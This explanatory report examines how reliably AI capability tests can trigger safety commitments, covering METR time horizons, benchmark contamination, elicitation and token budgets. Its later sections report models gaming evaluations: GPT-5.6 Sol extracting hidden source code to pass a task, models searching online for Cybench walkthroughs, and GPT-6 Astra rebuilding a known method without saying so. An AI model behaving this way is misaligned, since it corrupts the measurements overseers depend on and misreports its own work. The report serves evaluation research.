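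By May 2026 the best models were again close to the limit of the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR responded with a harder suite, TH2, and published the results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is between the two recent rates from TH1.1, so results on the longer tasks showed no sign of a slowdown.

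TH2 includes some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. METR also tested models on work that depends on judgment, and they did badly. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

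The likely explanation is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. It is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. A commitment about the automation of AI research has to cover both kinds of work. The time horizon may be a good guide to how soon AI can carry out experiments, but it is a much weaker guide to how soon AI can decide which ones are worth doing.

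### How much depends on the statistics?

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its software was supposed to choose the values of a and b that best fitted the results, but it also applied a small penalty to large values of b. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to prevent extreme estimates, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest ones, and a flatter curve crosses later. The mistake had therefore exaggerated the best models' 50% horizons, as METR (2026) explained in a research note later that month.

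The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, was corrected to 11 hours 59 minutes, so its earlier figure can't have been much above 15 hours. If a commitment had set a limit between the old and new figures, the model's measured horizon would have been above it in February and below it in March, even though the model hadn't changed.

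The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is far wider than the correction. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from early March, Cotra (2026) considered her software forecasts much too conservative. She still didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because few tasks are that long and the human completion times for most of the long ones are guesses.

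METR's note also reports what happens to the Opus 4.6 figure under other reasonable choices:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard curve, after the correction | 12 hours |
| The same, if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
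| Private tasks only, and adjusted for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The nine-hour result is the strangest, because the model would have received a lower score if it had done better on the test. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve would give a strong model almost no chance of failing them, so fitting these failures flattens the curve and moves its 50% point toward longer tasks. METR found a large effect of this kind only for Opus 4.6, the model nearest the upper end of the test's range. But a developer could in principle stay under a time-horizon limit by making its model more reliable at trivial tasks, which would be a legitimate improvement.

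When the horizon is measured on private tasks alone, almost all of the drop comes from excluding the five RE-Bench problems, which are public. Opus 4.6 did extremely well on several of these, including one at which its predecessor had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR concludes that a few tasks can greatly change a model's horizon, and it considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

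The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those where the person timed was unusually slow or the researcher guessed too high.

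METR estimated the effect in two ways. First, it counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by 10–15%. Second, it added extra random errors to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without any errors. This lowered the Opus 4.6 horizon by 36%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

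The choice of curve matters less. METR tried eleven alternatives, and for recent models the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results not used to fit it was also one of the simplest, and used the same slope b for every model.

### What did outside re-analyses find?

Two outside re-analyses from late 2026 tested different parts of the method. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount (the straight-line term b log₂ t in the formula). Using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that could rise at any rate but never fall. They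 also estimated how hard each task was for AIs directly from the pattern of passes and fails.

They found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, the relationship is close to METR's straight line. So a model needs only a small improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, and a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, they tested it on families of tasks left out of the fitting. It did better than the shared-slope version of METR's method on all twelve of their accuracy measures.

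This mostly changes the estimates for older models. The horizons that moved were those between 2 and 15 minutes, for models from around the time of GPT-4, and some of the new estimates are outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest models, the methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates of each model's underlying ability, without conversion into human time, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability at these tasks, even where the conversion into minutes is poor.

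Difficulty may flatten again for longer tasks, which would make a trigger less reliable. No task in their data takes longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue beyond that. Suppose a company promised to act at a horizon of one month and to start preparing at one week. If difficulty were nearly flat between a week and a month, one modest improvement might take a model past both thresholds, leaving the company no time to prepare. If difficulty rose steeply there, the company might prepare years too soon. A safety margin set as a multiple of the horizon only works if someone has checked how difficulty rises with task length in that range.

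The other re-analysis looked at the stopwatch. METR's standard calculation treats each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons with allowance for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the guesses. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable:

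- The confidence intervals grew by 14% when they included uncertainty about the human times.
- Horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR averages only the times of successful human attempts. People who give up would mostly have been slow to finish, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for failed attempts therefore raises the horizons, while METR's adjustment for random errors lowers them. Neither analysis includes the other's correction, and applying only the one that suits an argument would be a mistake.

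The factor of 2.3 is hypothetical, since nobody has shown that METR's experts are that much slower or faster than the right comparison group. But it is plausible, because METR says its human times are probably too long for professionals who already know a project. A commitment about how an AI could help a lone hacker needs different human times from one about how it could help an experienced team.

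If every human time is too long by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change, because every horizon is too long by that factor and the ratio between two models stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler identifies one way this could happen, which can't be tested with the available data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

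### Objections to the measure

The most common objection is that METR's tasks are too clean compared with real work, which involves unclear goals, other people and results that no program can score. METR agrees. In its own studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance was substantially lower when reviewers judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do everything an experienced employee does in a day, let alone automate jobs.

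METR-style horizons may be far longer than the horizons AI achieves in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the two using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are uncertain because Naam derived the METR-style horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and because the 80% horizon is especially sensitive to the choice of curve. Even if the true gap were a third as large, a commitment about real research work would need a very different number from one about METR's tasks.

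Critics also object that performance on software tasks is weak evidence about other fields. METR replies that it found similar exponential growth in other domains, although the horizons themselves varied widely, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Nathan Witkin argues in "Against the METR Graph" (Transformer, January 2026) that this isn't independent support, because the other benchmarks share METR's weaknesses: many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. Agreement between the benchmarks is weak evidence if they all have the same errors.

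Witkin is right that the comparisons aren't independent, but the errors they share would have different effects. Guessed times could make every horizon too long without producing a steady exponential trend. Training aimed at the tests could produce such a trend, and the gap between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that need judgment is consistent with that. A time horizon also has little meaning in fields where human time doesn't predict which tasks are hard for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on tasks about understanding video, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of office work.

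Biology, where many of the most serious commitments apply, may be a case like that. For example, a time horizon for software wouldn't have reflected the wrong advice that models gave novices in the mid-2025 laboratory trial. The time horizon best suits commitments about hacking and AI research, because METR's tasks come from those fields.

METR has partly addressed the shortage of long tasks. TH1.1 doubled their number, which lowered the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, one fewer than in the old version. Paying several experts to work for a week each is expensive, and some of them will fail the task. As tasks get longer, the "human time" is therefore increasingly someone's estimate of how long the work would take.

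The last dispute is about the shape of the trend. METR fits an exponential, which means a constant doubling time. In its 2025 paper, this fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown, and without one the data can't show where the ceiling would be. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) tested the newer TH1.1 data with a different statistical method and found four reasonable trends that fitted about equally well and agreed about the past, but gave very different forecasts.

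This undermines a company's plan to have its safeguards ready by a date it extrapolated from the trend line, but not a trigger that responds to horizons as METR measures them, because such a trigger needs no forecast.

### From an error in level to an error in date

A horizon that is wrong by a factor of two sounds useless as a limit. But horizons grow so quickly that a large error in level becomes a fairly small error in time. If the horizon doubles every D months and the measurement is wrong by a factor of F, a trigger fires too early or too late by

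log₂(F) × D months

The base-2 logarithm of the error factor gives the error in doublings. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which is 4.3 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months and 8.4 months if it is seven.

| Error in the horizon | Doublings | Error in date, doubling every 3.6 months | Error in date, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too high (about METR's largest correction in March 2026) | 0.3 | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
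| Factor of 2.3 (ErnestScribbler's systematic error) | 1.2 | 4.3 months | 8.4 months |
| Factor of 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| Factor of 33 (Naam's gap for OpenAI) | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |

A trigger fires early if the measured horizon is too long and late if it is too short, and firing late is usually more dangerous. The interval for Opus 4.6 shows how uneven the two risks can be. Suppose a company had set its limit at 12 hours. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the trigger would have fired about four months early if the model's true horizon was 5.3 hours, or about nine months late if it was 66 hours.

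Whether a four-month error matters depends on what the company has to do in that time. Anthropic's stricter protections against weapons misuse took at least seven months to build, so a warning that arrived four months late would have used up more than half of that time. Faster progress shrinks the error in months, but also leaves less time between the warning and the danger. The error is 1.2 doublings at either pace, so a company can allow for it by dividing its limit by 2.3.

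The formula assumes that the error stays the same size and that the doubling time is known. The doubling time matters more the further away the limit is. Going from 12 hours to 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, takes 3.7 doublings, which would take a little over 13 months at the recent rate and 26 months at the older one. The choice of rate therefore shifts the date by about a year, far more than a factor of 2.3 in the human times would. If Naam is right that the gap between METR-style estimates and real work is growing, the two have different doubling times, and a fixed correction can't convert one into the other.

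## How much does exposure to the test raise a score?

A model that has already seen a test can score well on it without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In recent experiments, researchers who trained models on a benchmark's questions, or on close copies of them, typically raised the score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect of exposure on a commercial model's score is much harder to estimate, because the leading companies don't publish their training data.

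### Four routes to a higher score

Public test questions get into training data because developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web, and their filters miss some of the questions. Olmo 3 is an open model whose training data anyone can search, and its developers had tried to remove test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) still found that the data contained word-for-word copies of about half the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The Olmo team has since corrected the mistake.

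Paraphrases and translations are harder to remove because most filters look for matching strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues also searched Olmo 3's data for examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these near-copies.

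An AI agent with web access can also look up the answer during the test. This makes the score just as misleading as contamination does, though it isn't strictly contamination because the answer need not have been in the training data.

Lastly, a developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the test without using any of its questions. That isn't contamination either. The model does get better at such tasks, but the skill may be narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. SWE-bench, for example, is a test of software engineering, but all its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model could get much better at fixing bugs in those projects and only slightly better at other programming.

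Training on paraphrased test questions makes contamination hard to distinguish from narrow skill. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples. They also trained the same models, from the same starting point, with 500 of those examples replaced by reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Each of those questions had four near-copies, the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's data. On the other half of MuSR, which had no copies in the training data, the exposed models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the unexposed ones.

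The exposed models can't have memorised those questions, so they must have learned something about solving MuSR problems in general. It is unclear whether the skill extends any further. Olmo 3 did no better on a similar benchmark of detective puzzles, but its score there was near chance from the start, and one of the other models improved slightly. Part of Olmo 3's gain on MuSR is also due to the unexposed version getting worse during training.

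### How to detect exposure

The most direct check is to write new questions that match the old ones and see whether the score falls. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this on models that other researchers had trained on known amounts of test material. Models trained on the real test questions scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, after a correction for differences in difficulty. Models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate practice material showed no such gap.

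The correction matters a great deal. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases because the new wording was harder. The check also fails to detect models trained on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng detected those models only by using entirely new questions.

When Xiao and Cheng applied the check to 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, the rankings barely changed, and no model moved more than three places. That is reassuring for a customer choosing between models, but most triggers depend on the score itself. Because Xiao and Cheng treat Llama 2 as unexposed to the test and measure the other models against it, they can't show how much exposure has raised all the scores together.

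Another method compares a model's scores on questions from before and after the date when its training data ends. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench make this possible by collecting recent questions, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes. If a model does much better on the older questions, it has probably seen some of them, unless the newer ones are harder. Comparing models that could have seen a benchmark with models that couldn't works less well, because almost every model is newer than almost every benchmark. For 9 of 11 benchmarks, Xiao and Cheng had no unexposed model to compare. In a larger collection of 69 models, the unexposed ones were old and weak. On one set of school mathematics problems, exposure appeared to help or hurt depending on how Xiao and Cheng averaged the results.

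Researchers can also test a model's memory directly by hiding part of a question that nobody could deduce, such as a wrong option in a multiple-choice item, and asking the model to fill it in. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used such probes on six leading models with 513 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. They found signs of memorization for 72.5% of the questions, while a search for overlapping text flagged only 13.8%. They estimated that the overlap raised scores by 3 to 5 points, depending on the subject.

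The memory probe may detect exposure that text searches miss, but it may also count good guesses as memory. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes fill in the hidden part of even newly written questions, though much less often than with older benchmarks.

Deliberate cheating would take little effort. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers added three copies of six benchmarks to 10,000 ordinary training examples. A small model trained on the mixture scored 10.8 points higher on average than one trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, and its score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 22% to 40%. Cheating would also be hard to prove. Xiao and Cheng warn that a dishonest developer can evade every existing detection method.

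Answers that a model finds online are easier to detect, because the searches leave a record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined an agent's searches on six medical benchmarks. The agent could find the answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark. A leaked answer raises the score only if the agent would otherwise have got the question wrong. The effect on scores was at most 4%, and that was on a set of only 149 questions.

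The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has caught models searching for walkthroughs of Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles in xAI's draft limits. In at least 0.3% of the center's Cybench runs, the model succeeded by cheating. So far this looks like a minor source of score inflation, and testers can often prevent it by cutting off web access.

### SWE-bench Verified

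SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard public measure of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks is a real problem report from an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and discarded the ones they found faulty.

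On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't ask for.

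GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, even though faults like these should lower scores. One of the tasks required a parameter called "edit_only", which the report didn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had such a parameter.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's identification code. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points exposure added. The 31 nearly impossible tasks account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, which gives a rough idea of the scale, though the model may have solved some of them by guessing well.

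Six weeks later, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. To score that high, the model must have passed at least 50 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI considered faulty. Either the audit overstated how many of them were impossible, or the model guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a check for memorisation, in which an AI auditor compared each fix with the official one and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of that part of the document, the improvement held up however strictly Anthropic excluded suspicious fixes. This is good evidence that the model did not copy code, but weaker evidence against cases like "edit_only", where a model remembers an unstated requirement and then writes its own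 fix.

In April, Mythos Preview would have triggered a commitment with a limit of 90% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had already said that improvements on the test no longer meant much. In May, however, Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, still called SWE-bench "a reliable proxy" for coding ability. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure. But *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro and raises memorisation as a possible reason.

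### A test that expired within months

A test of whether a model can invent a method stops working once that method is in the model's training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of invention by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method produced 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

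Newer models came out before Epoch had finished writing up the results, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its account of the work, but it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO", so Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. The test was still informative about the newer models, since neither fully matched a method it already knew, but it no longer measured whether they could invent one.

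A trigger defined as "invents a method as good as SDPO" would therefore have lost its meaning less than a year after the method was published. Epoch plans to repeat the exercise, and each repeat will require a recent discovery. Discoveries differ in difficulty, so 15% of one method's gain may not represent the same ability as 15% of another's.

### Training for a known test

A developer can train for a test without seeing the questions if it knows roughly what the tasks are. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, applies this argument to METR's time horizon. In 2025 the best models had horizons of between one and four hours, and only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. Public descriptions show that most tasks of about that length were hacking puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A company could buy or generate similar tasks and train on them, and one or two extra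 successes would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon. According to the post, companies already train heavily on these kinds of work for commercial reasons, though it doesn't accuse any of them of deliberately gaming the measure.

The argument about small numbers is convincing, and it still applies to the longest tasks in METR's later suites. The post is less convincing when it suggests that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of curve. A METR employee replied that many other curves produce the same trend. Another commenter pointed out that solving one more task keeps a model on the trend only if the model comes out at the right time.

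How much this matters depends on the commitment. If a company trains a model on hacking puzzles and its task horizon rises, the model has become better at hacking, which is what the trigger for a commitment about hacking should detect. The same rise would be misleading as a trigger for a commitment about AI research as a whole.

Leaving tasks out of training can also lower a horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task that takes two to four hours. There were only six of these, mostly hacking puzzles, and according to the post, Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking.

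### What inflation does to a trigger

Inflated scores make a trigger fire early. As with errors in the time horizon, an error of a given size shifts the date less when progress is faster. In the six months before OpenAI's announcement, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about one point a month, so ten points of inflation would have made a trigger fire about ten months early. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the score rose by 13 points in two months. At that pace, ten points of inflation would make a trigger fire only about six weeks early.

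Exposure does much less harm when a commitment uses a test to rule out an ability. If a model fails even though it has seen some of the questions, its real ability is probably lower still. The exception is a rule like G42's, which presumes a model is safe if it scores below another organisation's cleared model. If exposure has raised the cleared model's score more, the rule could pass a model that is stronger than the cleared one. Xiao and Cheng's results suggest that such differences are rare, at least among older public models.

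Inflation also gives the developer grounds to dispute the result. If the limit is 60% and its model scores 63%, the developer can argue that a few points came from exposure. It may well be right, and outsiders can't check without its training data. A commitment could settle this in advance by counting the reported score unless the developer shows, with matched new questions from an independent tester, that the model would have scored below the limit without the exposure. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer because it holds the training data.

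### Should the questions be secret?

Secret questions can't leak into training data through the web, but outsiders have no way to check them. Any group of engineers could have found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks are public. A company that disputed its result on a secret test would have to trust the tester that the questions were fair. Secrecy also weakens with use, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the questions there.

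A common compromise is for a third party to hold the questions, as METR does with most of its tasks. Epoch AI has gone further and tested models on its own staff's work. Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's public index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Tasks like these are unlikely to be in anyone's training data, but nobody else can easily repeat the test.

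Some measures preserve part of the public's ability to check a test. NIST suggests that benchmark developers consider sharing solutions only on request. OpenAI recommends password protection and "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that help developers find test material in their training data and remove it. Epoch has started to publish independent reviews of benchmark quality, as Stewart announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Such a reviewer could inspect a private test in confidence and publish a verdict. The test's owner could also release old questions after replacing them, so that outsiders could at least check past results.

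A private test set can be useful even if it is small. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that in an ageing public benchmark, much of the useful information comes from the few questions that are still hard and unseen by models. But chance affects scores more on a small set, which is a serious drawback for a trigger with a fixed limit.

Benchmark owners can also publish half of the questions, keep the other half private and compare the scores. If the halves are equally difficult, a large gap would reveal memorised answers. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that near-copies of some questions raised scores on the rest of the benchmark by about 10 points. This effect would raise scores on both halves, so the comparison would miss it. To detect it, they recommend also reporting a different benchmark from the same field, on which the model already does much better than guessing. If only the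 original score has risen, the gain probably comes from exposure to the test more than from better knowledge of the subject.

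## How much does a result depend on how the model is tested?

Exposure to a test makes a model look more capable than it is. Weak testing has the opposite effect, and the error can be larger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skill. Its *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that the best models' 80% time horizon on these tests rose from about two hours to about 14 when testers let the same models do up to twenty times as much work on each task.

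Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the test shows and what a determined user could get out of the same model. The gap depends on the user, because someone with an ordinary subscription can rewrite the prompt and try again, while someone who has stolen the weights can retrain the model. Under METR's template for developers behind the frontier, a company may call a task "robustly not doable" only after making the sort of effort that a malicious actor with the full weights and code might make. That could include training the model to attempt harmful tasks, giving it whatever tools help most, or setting several copies to work together.

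### How METR runs a test

Several choices in METR's procedure for measuring time horizons can change the result. METR's staff start with a small "dev set" of tasks that don't count towards the score. They use these tasks to see how a new model behaves, choose a scaffold, and fix failures unrelated to ability. Tuning the setup on the scored tasks instead would inflate the score.

In the main test, the model attempts each task six times, for a total of roughly a thousand runs. Each run has a time limit and a token budget, which covers both what the model reads and what it writes. (A token is a chunk of text, usually a little shorter than a word.) Afterwards METR checks whether the budget was large enough, and several people review any runs that software or staff flagged as possible cheating.

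Looking for irrelevant failures matters because they nearly always lower a score. In one set of runs, the scoring program rejected correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. METR noticed only because it was looking for tasks on which one scaffold did much worse than another. Other failures are harder to classify. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. That may be a real weakness, or a clearer prompt might have fixed it.

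The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how testers combine them. METR counts every run, so a task that a model completes once in six runs counts mostly as a failure. An attacker, however, may need only one success. If each attempt has an independent one-in-six chance, 20 attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. But the attacker must be able to tell which attempt worked, and repetition doesn't help with tasks that the model always fails.

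Even published reference scores can mix these methods. In METR's template, GPT-4o's 57.4% on ProtocolQA, a test of repairing laboratory protocols, is a "consensus" score based on 32 answers to each question, while its 20% on BioLP-bench comes from single attempts. A company that set its ProtocolQA limit just below 57.4%, then tested its own model with one answer per question, would probably find out late that the model had reached the limit. The o1 and o1-preview figures in the same rows come from versions with safety measures, so they may understate those models' knowledge.

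### Does the scaffold matter?

METR normally uses one of two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each step, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the best-rated action. Sceptics have asked whether models would do much better with commercial coding tools, which companies have worked hard to refine for their own models.

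Claude Code and Codex don't seem to give models longer time horizons than METR's own scaffolds do. In February, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared their horizons with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It then resampled the results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Codex may have been slightly worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

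One reason is that people normally use these tools interactively and check the work as it goes. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR's setup for the two tools was also rough, and it thinks better prompting could moderately improve the results.

The finding is good evidence that one competent general-purpose scaffold is about as good as another for software tasks. It provides little evidence about scaffolds built with specialised tools for a particular kind of harm. It also doesn't justify requiring every developer to use the same scaffold. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so a rule that named either scaffold would favour one company.

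There is less evidence about the effect of further training. OpenAI sells GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for programming, which might benefit more from the Codex scaffold. The METR researcher who ran the comparison doubted that it would more than double the horizon. We can't infer from this guess about a commercial product how far a thief could get by retraining stolen weights for one purpose.

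### The token budget

The token budget can make a much bigger difference than the scaffold. AISI tested models on several benchmarks with increasing budgets. Models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed 50 million. On two sets of software tasks, raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On one of these, TerminalBench, scores kept improving at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report.

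Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the cheapest successful run on each task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's. The relationship is roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between 0.7 and 1.0

so a task ten times as long takes between five and ten times as many tokens. An hour of human work costs an agent millions of tokens, and a week of it costs billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that determine a strong model's time horizon. In one AISI exercise, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished until it had at least 30 million tokens.

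The returns diminish, however. In earlier work on hacking, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is a little over four doublings, so getting the same gain again would take a billion tokens per attempt.

In METR's February comparison, quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, barely changed the time horizon. This result and AISI's seem to conflict, but I expect both are right for the models and budgets tested. METR started from more than three times AISI's lower budget and used different tasks. Opus 4.5 was also released in 2025, and AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a check on last year's model is a poor reason to keep last year's budget.

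Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. If so, tests with small token budgets underestimate models most in hacking and software, the fields that time horizons cover best.

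### What to do with runs that cheat

A reward hack is a run that passes by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. Testers have to decide how to count these runs, and for some recent models that decision affects the result more than any other part of the procedure.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

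| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

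A commitment with a 24-hour limit would have been triggered under two of these rules but not the third. METR's standard rule makes sense for a commitment about AI research, since a faked result is no use to a laboratory. The rule can still hide ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have done the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. For a commitment about hacking, getting around a test's restrictions may be close to the skill the commitment is about. It is best to repair the faulty tasks and run them again. If there is no time, the commitment should at least name its rule beforehand and treat the model as unmeasured when reasonable rules put it on different sides of the limit.

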